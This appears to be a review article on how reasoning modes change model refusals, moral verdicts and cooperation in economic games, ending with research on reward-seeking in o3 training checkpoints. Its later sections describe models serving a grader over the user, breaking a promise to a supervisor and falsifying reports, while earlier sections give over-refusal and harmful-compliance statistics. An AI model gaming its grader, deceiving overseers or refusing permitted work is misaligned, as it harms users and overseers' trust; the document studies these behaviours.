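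Yan and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so thinking may have made Qwen3 worse at recognising harmful requests or just more willing to answer anything.

### A proposed cause in the attention heads

To look for the cause, Yan and colleagues examined the activations of Qwen3-4B. Like Zhu and colleagues, they computed a direction that separates refusing from complying, and scored each token by how far its activation points in that direction. With thinking off, the scores of refused and answered requests separated clearly in the later layers, most clearly at the end of the user's turn and inside the empty thinking block. With thinking on, the two groups overlapped throughout the trace. A similar direction for harmfulness separated harmful from harmless requests in both settings, so the model seems to have detected harm whether thinking was on or off.

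Yan and colleagues then looked for attention heads that might carry the refusal signal. With thinking off, some heads attended strongly to the empty thinking block as the model began its answer. Disabling these heads weakened the refusal signal more than disabling random heads did. The researchers propose that these heads support refusal by attending to the block when it contains no reasoning. In their account, when the block contains a reasoning trace, the model relies instead on its own reasons for helping.

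The experiment is decent evidence that these heads contribute to the refusal signal, but weaker evidence that they explain the effect of thinking. With thinking on, there is no empty block to attend to, and the first token the model writes begins a trace, not an answer. The heads would therefore attend to something else whether or not they had any role in refusal. Yan and colleagues also measured the effect of switching off heads by the probe's scores, not by counting refusals. They studied only the 4B model, although thinking had its largest effect in the 32B. A stronger test would stop these heads from attending to a finished trace and count how many harmful answers turned into refusals.

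Yan and colleagues also suggest that lazy habits of reasoning, such as seeking easy confirmation of a first idea, are to blame. To test this, they began the model's thinking with a sentence that either committed it to such a habit or told it to avoid the habit. Across eight models and three habits, harmful compliance was about 10 points higher with the lazy version. But most of that increase came from model families other than Qwen3. Averaged over the three habits, the difference was +2.4 points in Qwen3-4B and −2.1 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so these habits probably don't explain why thinking made the Qwen3 models less safe.

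### Predicting the answer from the first thinking token

If whether a model will refuse is already determined before it starts thinking, the content of the trace may hardly matter. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) investigated this in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful requests, most of them jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless requests that sound suspicious. Four classifiers labelled each final answer as a refusal or not.

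They first trained a logistic regression probe on the model's activations at the first token of the trace to estimate the probability that the model would refuse each request. They tested the probe on requests held out from training and measured its success by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

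The four models' scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. A probe given only the first word the model wrote did little better than guessing, so the information was in the activations, not the visible text. It appeared mostly at the last few tokens of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart the activations of refused and answered requests were at each point in the trace. The separation was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again at the end. They found the same pattern in five other models, including Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which is Phi-4-Reasoning after additional RLVR. In that pair, at least, training on checkable answers does not seem to have moved the decision to refuse or answer into the trace.

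### What happens when the thinking stops early

The next experiment cut traces short. For each request, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces, cut them at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut trace. With q for the share of those eight answers that were refusals,

continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q) over the traces

A trace contributes 0 if all eight of its answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. Suppose six of the eight traces, cut at the 20% mark, lead only to refusals, one leads to seven refusals and one non-refusal, and one leads to four refusals and four non-refusals. The first six contribute 0 each, the seventh contributes 4 × 0.875 × 0.125 ≈ 0.44, and the eighth contributes 1, so the continuation variance is 1.44 / 8 ≈ 0.18. If a coin toss decided each answer, the continuation variance would be 0.875 on average.

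All four models scored below 0.2 at the 20% mark and lower still after more thinking. Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking rarely changes the outcome, but this measure can't establish that. The model appears to answer from the cut trace without thinking further. A model that always refused after 20% of its thinking and always complied after all of it would have zero continuation variance at both points, even though the thinking had reversed every decision. Detecting such reversals requires comparing q for the same trace at different cuts.

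Ri and colleagues ran a more direct experiment, comparing full traces with empty ones. They sampled 32 answers to each request in each condition and labelled the request by the majority. Depending on the model and the set of requests, 70% to 97% of requests got the same label in both conditions.

That result is consistent with the large effects in Qwen3, because thinking can make a model much less safe while leaving most of its decisions unchanged. In Yan and colleagues' test, thinking tripled Qwen3-32B's rate of harmful compliance on HEx-PHI, from 7.6% to 23.1%. If thinking never turned a harmful answer into a refusal, then the label changed for only 15.5% of the requests and stayed the same for the other 84.5%.

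When labels did change, they didn't consistently change for the better. Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more willing to answer, which raised harmful compliance and lowered over-refusal. It made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse, with the opposite effects. Forcing the models to think past their normal stopping point made little further difference.

Ri and colleagues conclude that thinking doesn't improve the balance between the two errors, because no model clearly improved on both. That standard is demanding, and it doesn't account for the size of each change. If thinking prevented 100 harmful answers but caused 10 needless refusals, it would fail this test, even though many operators would accept the exchange.

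### Idle thinking or easy requests?

The probe may succeed because thinking has almost no effect on the response, or because most of the requests are easy, meaning that the model would respond the same way nearly every time, even if that response is wrong. Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of the harmful requests, so the jailbreaks apparently made its response to most of them close to certain before it began thinking. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that early predictability is not a fault in itself. They also cite work on ordinary reasoning problems, where probes predict the answer early for easy questions but much less well for hard ones.

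Their analysis of individual sentences helps to separate the explanations. Three language models labelled each sentence of a trace as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces changed direction at least once. To test whether a change affected the final answer, Ri and colleagues sampled 100 answers from the trace as it stood before the change and 100 from the trace as it stood after. In 71% to 92% of cases, the refusal rate did not differ significantly between the two sets.

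However, about three quarters of the changes in direction came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed, so the outcome was still open in only about a quarter of cases. Between 8% and 29% of all changes had a significant effect on the answer. If most of these effective changes came while the outcome was open, thinking had a good deal of influence there. Nearly all the effective changes also moved the answer in the direction the text suggested. They occurred about once in every ten traces in Qwen3-8B and once in every five in Olmo-3-7B-Think.

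So the evidence fits a model whose choice to refuse or answer is usually settled before it starts thinking, but sometimes depends on the thinking. A direct test would use only requests that the model refuses between 20% and 80% of the time without thinking. If thinking helps, the model should refuse the harmful requests more often and the harmless ones less often when thinking is on. The 32 samples per request would be enough to try this. The test would need to use half of the samples taken without thinking to choose the requests and the other half as the baseline. Otherwise, some requests would qualify by luck and then seem to change even if thinking had no effect.

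### Training a model to think about safety rules

Thinking makes one model more compliant and another more cautious, probably because the two have learned to use it for different purposes. RLVR on mathematics rewards traces that work out how to complete the task. A model with that habit may begin planning how to fulfil a harmful request, as Qwen3-4B did with the GameStop question.

Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains models to reason about explicit safety rules before answering. A model trained this way should use its reasoning trace to check whether the rules allow it to help, as well as to work out how. More thinking then gives it more chances to notice that a request breaks a rule, but also more chances to misapply a rule to a harmless request.

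This would explain the results for GPT-OSS-20B, which refused more of both kinds of request with thinking switched on. OpenAI developed deliberative alignment, so the model may well have had such training. But GPT-OSS-20B also differs from the other three models in its pretraining, size and refusal policy, and results from one model aren't enough to tell which difference matters.

Another experiment by Ri and colleagues shows what happens when a model gets an instruction to think about safety without any training to do so. They began each trace with the words "Let's think about safety first". All the figures below are with thinking on, before and after adding that sentence:

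| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% |

The sentence made every model refuse more, but the increase in refusals of harmless requests varied a lot. In Qwen3-8B, refusals of harmful requests rose by 19 points and refusals of harmless ones by 7.5. In Phi-4-Reasoning, they rose by 15 and 33 points respectively, which is a poor tradeoff. GPT-OSS-20B changed least, perhaps because its thinking already covered safety.

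Training on examples of safety reasoning had much larger effects, which differed by model. After SFT on STAR-1, Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance fell from 86.9% to 41.0% and its over-refusal rose from 6.0% to 45.5%. The same training raised GPT-OSS-20B's harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7% and lowered its over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8%. Imitating another model's safety reasoning may have replaced a more cautious habit that GPT-OSS-20B already had.

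To test whether deliberative training determines if thinking raises or lowers refusals, one could train two copies of a hybrid model on the same requests and final answers but with different traces. The first copy's traces would work through the safety rules, and the second's would be of similar length but not mention them. Both copies would then answer harmful and harmless requests with thinking on and off. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026), which covers hybrid models that also take images, defines harmful compliance and over-refusal rates separately for each setting, and this experiment would need the same four rates for each copy. If the explanation is right, thinking should raise refusals in the first copy and lower them, or leave them unchanged, in the second.

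Developers can already publish these numbers for their own products. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) covers refusals with both standard and extended thinking. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports an overall refusal rate of 0.23% on harmless requests and notes that extended thinking raised it. Thinking also raised over-refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, from a far higher level, but the suspicious-sounding requests that Ri and colleagues chose were probably much harder than Anthropic's.

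## Comparing moral judgements and cooperation

Researchers testing refusal decide in advance which requests a model should refuse and then count the errors, but many questions about values have no set answer to score against. *MOREBENCH* (2025) is a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with marking criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. To check the criteria, two groups of experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions on the same 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference well within chance.

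We can check whether a chat model and a reasoning model reach different verdicts, whether each keeps its verdict when only irrelevant details change, and what reasons each gives. But we can't judge a reasoning model's values by how often it reaches the right verdict.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to argue moral cases in a tournament that the models also judged. It concluded that training can make decisions more consistent without improving the judgement behind them. Length can also distort scores for stated reasons. On *MOREBENCH*, small models often outscored larger ones from the same family, perhaps because they wrote longer thinking traces that met more of the criteria. A reasoning model could have the same advantage over a chat model.

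### Refusals that looked like moral views

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl asked whether better reasoning makes models more utilitarian, meaning more likely to choose whatever produces the most good overall. They reported in 2025 that answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini supported pulling the lever 99% of the time, compared with 42% for the chat model GPT-4o.

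Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with GPT-4o and three other models and varied the wording. The original prompt mentions the trolley problem by name and asks "Should I pull the lever?" Other versions describe the scene or ask whether the act is morally permissible. In the footbridge version of the dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge. These are the percentages of yes answers, from 100 requests each:

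| Model | Lever, original wording | Lever, scene described | Footbridge, scene described | Footbridge, "permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (chat) | 14 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini (chat) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 43 | 9 |

The difference in the lever case disappeared once the prompt described the scene. With the original wording, GPT-4o gave no clear answer 69% of the time, so its low score mostly reflected refusals and evasions, not a moral objection. In the footbridge case, the reasoning models said yes more often when the prompt described the scene. But when the question was about permissibility, o3's share of yes answers fell from 43% to 9%, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0% to 92%. A study that used only one of these wordings could therefore have reached a very different conclusion from a study that used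 another.

GPT-4o-mini's answers also show why perfect consistency can mislead. It answered yes every time when asked whether to pull the lever, but it still answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether *not* to pull it.

Results also varied by date. The same version of GPT-4o answered yes to the original prompt 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% nine days later, perhaps because OpenAI had changed something in the service around the model. A fair comparison therefore needs to use several wordings, count refusals separately, and alternate requests between the two models over the same period.

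### Five models with thinking on and off

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, avoided differences between models by changing only the thinking setting. Five models judged 100 scenarios, which included trolley problems, harmless taboos and current disputes such as predictive policing. Each model gave a yes-or-no verdict and chose an ethical label for its reasoning from six options, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties and rules). Madur sampled three answers per scenario in each setting and compared the majority answers:

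| Model | Verdict changed | Label changed | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Some of these changes would have happened by chance even if the setting had stayed the same. If a model is evenly split on a scenario, its three samples will disagree 75% of the time, and two majority votes will differ 50% of the time. We should therefore expect about two changes by chance for every three scenarios with mixed samples, and fewer if the model leans one way. In Madur's data, samples were mixed on at most 7 scenarios for any model and setting, so chance would produce fewer than five changes on average. The changes in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 probably exceed that, GPT-5.5's are borderline, and a single change in Claude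 or Gemini is not evidence of an effect.

Madur concludes that thinking changes a model's stated rationale more often than its verdict. However, the rationale labels were already less stable than the verdicts, varying among the three samples on 4 to 22 scenarios. A model that switched between two labels on 22 scenarios could show about 15 changes by chance. Running each model twice with thinking off would give the baseline needed to tell whether thinking affects the labels at all.

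Madur also measured whether the five models agreed with each other, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement between the models, measured by alpha, was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with it on. Agreement can stay the same while individual verdicts change, because some changes increase agreement and others reduce it. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed with thinking off, the average number of agreeing pairs, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7 with thinking on. On four of the 79 scenarios where they had all agreed, one model's verdict then differed from the rest.

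The convergence on disputed scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks. A four-to-one split leaves six agreeing pairs and a three-to-two split leaves four, so an average of 5.4 agreeing pairs means that in about 15 of the 21 disputes, one model disagreed with the other four. If that model switches its answer for any reason, all ten pairs agree. Madur picked these scenarios because the models had disagreed, so some would probably have moved closer to agreement on a second run with thinking still off. Madur calls the result suggestive, and the 95% interval for the change in alpha on these scenarios runs from −0.05 to 0.36.

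The scenarios also tested consistency. Each model gave both wordings the same verdict in at least nine of ten reworded pairs, with thinking on or off. Ten other sets of scenarios varied only details such as a person's race, age or nationality. With thinking on, the number of these sets with inconsistent verdicts fell from three to one in DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one in each of GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. Madur considers this a reason to turn thinking on where fairness matters, but the improvement amounts to four sets across three models.

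The study has other limits. One person wrote all the scenarios, in English, and no panel of ethicists checked them. Many are classic examples that the models have probably seen in training. The amount of thinking also varied widely, from Claude's 33 tokens, barely a sentence or two, to 80 times as many for Qwen3.5. Gemini's thinking could not be turned off completely, so its result compares minimal thinking with low thinking. The two models that thought most changed their verdicts most, but five models are too few to separate the effect of more thinking from the effects of other differences between them.

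### Six pairs on 640 trolley problems

Samway and colleagues found a clearer shift in an earlier study. They gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Another model sorted the reasons in each response into consequentialist ones, which concern outcomes, and deontological ones. One score is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. A second score, from 0 to 1, measures how readily the model saved the larger group.

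| Pair | Reasons | Saving the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B and QwQ 32B | −0.09 → 0.18 | 0.77 → 0.93 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B, thinking off and on | −0.04 → 0.13 | 0.92 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking off and on | −0.23 → −0.01 | 0.95 → 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.08 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B | −0.12 → −0.09 | 0.74 → 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

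On average, the reasoning models gave more consequentialist reasons (p = 0.041) and were more willing to save the larger group (p = 0.043). Samway and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the reasoning models better at weighing numbers.

The pairs don't support that explanation very well. Two compare a hybrid model with itself, so training can't account for the difference. Two more use Llama models distilled from R1. These had no reinforcement learning of their own, and neither started from the chat model in its pair. The last two reasoning models are QwQ, which started from the Qwen2.5-32B base model rather than a finished chat model, and R1, which hardly differed from V3. Three of the chat models also scored at least 0.92 on saving the larger group, which left little room for an increase, and the large increases all came in the other three pairs.

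The prompts also differed. Samway and colleagues told only the chat models to reason before deciding, and for the reasoning models they scored the traces. Whether a model writes its reasons before or after its decision can change this score a lot. Averaged over all the models in the study, the score was 0.05 for reasons written before the decision and 0.23 for reasons written after it. This 0.18 difference is slightly larger than the average difference of 0.16 between the chat and reasoning models.

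Whether models reasoned or decided first also affected their choices. Those that reasoned first scored 0.79 on saving the larger group, compared with 0.64 for those that decided first. DPO, which uses no checker, also raised this score in all four models with suitable checkpoints, so a higher score is not specific to RLVR.

Samway and colleagues also repeated a request, up to ten times in total, if the model refused or used the wrong format. This gave them an answer to nearly every dilemma, but it would hide a difference in refusals like the one Himmelreich found.

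### Giving and punishing in economic games

Games with payoffs measure what a model chooses when its interests conflict with someone else's. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used six of them. In their prisoner's dilemma, the model and its partner each start with 100 points and simultaneously decide whether to give them all to the other, who receives double, or keep them:

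| | Partner gives | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives | 200 each | Model 0, partner 300 |
| Model keeps | Model 300, partner 0 | 100 each |

The model earns 100 more points by keeping its points than by giving them, whatever its partner does. But both players do better if both give than if both keep. The public goods game has the same conflict with four players, who can each contribute 100 points to a pool that doubles and is then split equally. In the dictator game, the model decides how much of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none.

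Li and Shirado played each game 100 times with four pairs of models or settings:

| Pair | Gave in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good | Share given as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

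The reasoning models gave less in every game. In groups that played the public goods game for ten rounds, this lowered everyone's earnings. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. Within mixed groups, however, o1 earned more than GPT-4o.

Some of the reasoning models were also less willing to punish free riders. In one game, the model sees a player take points from somebody else and can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o punished the taker 98% of the time and o1 59%. The drop was smaller for Gemini, from 100% for the chat model to 81% for the reasoning model. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more than the chat versions when somebody else was the victim, but less when the model itself was. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that in public goods games where players could join an institution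 with sanctions, chat models almost never free-rode and reasoning models did so much more often.

Only the Claude comparison keeps the weights fixed, and its drops of 4 and 6 points in the first two games are much smaller than those for OpenAI and Google. But Li and Shirado found a large effect of reasoning in GPT-4o, also with the weights fixed. GPT-4o's contributions to the public good fell from 96% to 33% when it worked through 15 steps of reasoning first. However, GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and the last step in one published example is to "ensure self-interest", so it is hard to separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of an instruction to be selfish.

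A larger study found that thinking had little effect on cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested with and without thinking, and its two cooperation rates were 39.3% and 39.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. Cooperation rates varied much more between models, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer explained more of the variation than reasoning ability did. However, the chat models could write out their reasoning before choosing, which may have reduced the difference between the thinking and non-thinking settings.

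The two studies also disagree about a chat model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas but only 8.3% of the time in Affonso's. Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, but retaliation can't explain the difference, because the model's cooperation rate never exceeded 18.5%, even in the first round. The wording may explain it, since Li and Shirado offered an option to "give" points to a partner, whereas Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters and listed the payoffs. If so, a high cooperation rate may partly measure how a chat model responds to words like "give".

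### Selfish values or a better grasp of the rules?

A model that keeps its points may give little weight to its partner's interests, or it may have worked out that keeping them always earns more and assumed that earning points was the goal. Li and Shirado explain in their prompts how players earn points but don't tell the model what to aim for. A model trained on problems with one correct answer could easily treat the game as another such problem.

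It helps to calculate how much concern for others each choice requires. Let w be the value that a model places on a point for somebody else, relative to a point for itself. Giving in the prisoner's dilemma costs 100 points and brings the partner 200, so it is worthwhile if

200w > 100, or w > 1/2

A player who contributes to the public good loses a net 50 points, because a quarter of the doubled contribution comes back, and the other three players gain 150 between them. Contributing is worthwhile if w, the weight given to the other players' points, is above 1/3. A researcher could vary the multiplier to find where each model stops contributing. This would measure a shift in values better than the cooperation rate at a single multiplier, which can fall from nearly 100% to nearly 0% after a small change in w.

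But a single number, w, may not capture a model's values. DeepSeek-V3 gave away half its points in the dictator game, where each point given is worth one point to the partner. It gave points away in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, where each point given is worth two. A model with a fixed w would be more willing to give points away in the prisoner's dilemma. V3 may have followed a norm of equal shares in the dictator game and recognised the prisoner's dilemma as a textbook problem whose standard answer is to keep the points.

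The dictator game is also the best evidence that the chat and reasoning models differ in something other than how well they understand the game. The player doesn't have to predict a partner's move, and a chat model is unlikely to have missed that giving points away leaves it with fewer. The reasoning models still gave less in all four pairs. They may have had less generous values or been more inclined to assume that the aim was to keep points.

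de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested understanding more directly. They first had models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Both players got 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected, and if only one cooperated, that player got 2 and the other 7. Some partners were generous and usually rewarded cooperation, while others were extortionate and cooperated just enough to keep the model giving. The models also learned the partner's reputation and saw a facial expression after each round.

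The reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones, so they were far from uniformly selfish. De Melo and colleagues conclude that reasoning models relied more on the partner's strategy than the older chat models did, but the results differ by family. The share of variation explained by strategy, after setting aside the other factors, rose from 0.32 to 0.86 between the two Gemini models but hardly changed between the Claude models (0.96 and 0.95) or the GPT models (0.72 and 0.69).

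They then changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned the model more, whatever its partner did. In this "harmony game", even a completely selfish player should cooperate. The reasoning models cooperated every time, but the chat models did so only about 60% of the time, often because they were copying a partner who had defected. This suggests that the chat models' choices in the ordinary game came partly from imitation and poor understanding, so their cooperation there is weak evidence of generous values.

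Thinking during the game was probably not the main reason for the improvement, because the reasoning models still cooperated almost every time in the harmony game with thinking set to its minimum. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that these models were also a newer generation, with different training data and safety training. The ability to think also did not guarantee consistent cooperation. At least two of the six open-weight models they tested were thinking models, but none of the six cooperated every time.

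Models that understood the rules still behaved differently. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 all played the harmony game perfectly, but they diverged in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, when a player can defect without fear of retaliation. With a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, and Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and expression. The difference could come from values, from different assumptions about the purpose of the game, or from a failure to consider what the last round allows. Affonso could not rule out such a failure in the Claude models that cooperated to the end.

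Telling the models what to aim for would help to separate these explanations. A researcher could tell a chat model and a reasoning model to maximise their own points, then to maximise the total for both players, and then give them no aim. If the two models behaved alike under the first two instructions but differently under the third, they would differ in their default aim. If the chat model still gave its points away when told to maximise its own, it would not have understood the game.

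### What bears on training with checkable answers

None of these experiments compares a model before and after RLVR. Madur's comparisons and those using the two Qwen3 hybrids, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Affonso's Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash test the effect of thinking in a finished model. The comparisons using distilled Llama models could show the effect of imitating R1's text, but only if the baselines were the models they started from. The rest compare products, including the comparisons with the largest drops in cooperation, between GPT-4o and o1 and between the two Gemini 2.0 models, and all those from de Melo and colleagues. R1 went through RLVR, but it also differs from V3 in other training stages.

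The Olmo 3 study of choices between gambles is closer to a direct test, and it found no systematic effect from the RLVR stage. But a gamble affects only the player, so the study can't show whether RLVR changes how a model weighs other people's interests.

*MOREBENCH* also provides indirect evidence on whether the skills that RLVR trains carry over to moral questions. Across the reasoning models tested, the quality of moral reasoning had almost no correlation with scores in mathematics, code or general knowledge. Those models differ in many other ways, so the result can't rule out an effect of RLVR. But it means that a large gain in mathematics is a poor reason to expect a model's moral reasoning to have improved.

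## Testing whether training makes a model serve its grader

A model may refuse harmful requests because its training taught it to avoid harm, or because it expects refusals to score well. In a test, it refuses either way, so the finding that RLVR has little effect on refusals doesn't show whether RLVR changes the reasons for them. The reasons matter because a model that refuses only to score well might comply when nobody is grading or when the grader rewards something else.

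RLVR could plausibly make a model serve its grader, because working out what the checker will accept helps with almost any problem that has a checker, while a trick for geometry problems helps only with geometry.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking is behaviour that gets the reward without doing the task as intended, for example when a model edits the tests that its code has to pass. Reward-seeking means that the model's beliefs about what its grader rewards guide its behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) count test scorers and the monitors of deployed models as graders too.

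Hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model that has picked up the habit of marking difficult tests as "skipped" hacks without thinking about reward. A model that seeks reward may never hack if it believes graders reward honesty.

In the study, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research mainly examined a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one test, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and ignored the user.

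Traces are an unreliable measure of such reasoning, though. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Telling the model in the prompt what its grader rewards is also an unreliable test, because a capable model may recognise it as one. When Højmark and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5, the model treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

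### Giving one checkpoint opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed before the test began. They fine-tuned it on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that treated a particular claim as true. The documents described what graders reward but never how AI models respond, so the model could not copy a behaviour from them.

Teaching the model only about the grader gave misleading results. If the documents state that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and the model then uses more of them, it may be serving the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made this kind of inference in an early trial. After reading that EU law required comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and used them.

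The final method therefore sets the grader against a rival authority, which can be users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The researchers make two copies of the same checkpoint. One learns that the grader prefers a feature f and the rival prefers its opposite, and the other learns the reverse. With R for the share of outputs that have the feature,

gap = R(grader prefers f, rival prefers the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, rival prefers f)

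If the first copy uses comprehensions in 60% of its outputs and the second in 50%, the gap is 10 points in the grader's favour. For most results, the researchers convert each rate R to log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)), before subtracting, which makes this gap 0.41. Rates of 99% and 89% are also 10 points apart, but their log-odds differ by 2.5, because a rate that is already high has little room to rise.

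### A growing pull towards the grader

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a part of o3's reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They chose three coding style choices (comprehensions or loops, double or single quotes, and two ways of handling errors) so that the model would have no strong reason of its own to prefer either option. With three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions, this took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

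Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap between the grader and each of the three other authorities grew in the grader's favour from the earliest to the latest checkpoint, with a probability of practically 1 in each case. The gaps among the other three stayed small and changed much less. The grader's gains were clear on short Python tasks, but on a test that combined coding with ethical dilemmas, the gap between grader and user more likely shrank than grew.

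Højmark and colleagues take the small changes in the other gaps as a sign that training specifically strengthened the grader's influence. This control is weaker than it looks. Let g be the grader's pull on the model, d the rival's pull, and k how strongly the model acts on the documents at all. If the pulls add up in log-odds, then

gap = 2k(g − d)

The grader's gap can grow because g rises, d falls or k rises. A rise in k would barely change the gaps between users, leadership and EU law, since those are small to begin with. So a late checkpoint that had only become better at using the documents (a higher k) could produce much the same pattern as one in which g had risen or d had fallen, as long as the early checkpoint already leaned towards the grader.

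There is some evidence that k did rise. All four checkpoints recalled the documents about equally well when asked directly, but the late one mentioned them more often while working. On the ten tests added to the original four, it did so in about 11% of its longest traces, compared with 1% for the early one. To correct for this difference, the researchers repeated the analysis using only outputs whose traces recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. But on each of the ten added tests, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs met this condition, so the comparison includes few of them. The correction makes a real increase in the grader's pull more likely, but the size of the increase remains uncertain.

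### Honesty that depends on the grader

A preference for double quotes does no harm, so the researchers ran the same experiment with honesty. In a test called Broken Promises Coding, the model needs a restricted tool to finish its task. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. These are the rates at which they broke the promise:

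| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) | Gap (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Each rate is based on about 300 attempts, so sampling error can't explain a difference this large. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports. In one published trace, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then wrote that the grader would run the tests, made the promise and broke it.

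The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards task completion did not make it dishonest. The other documents caused the large change, making it keep its promise 91% of the time. Apparently its default assumption was that graders reward task completion, and it became honest when that assumption changed. A developer who saw only the resulting 9% rate of broken promises might conclude that the model was fairly trustworthy.

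The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after training on either set of documents. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made both copies more honest, regardless of who the documents described as wanting honesty.

### Checking the measure on known models

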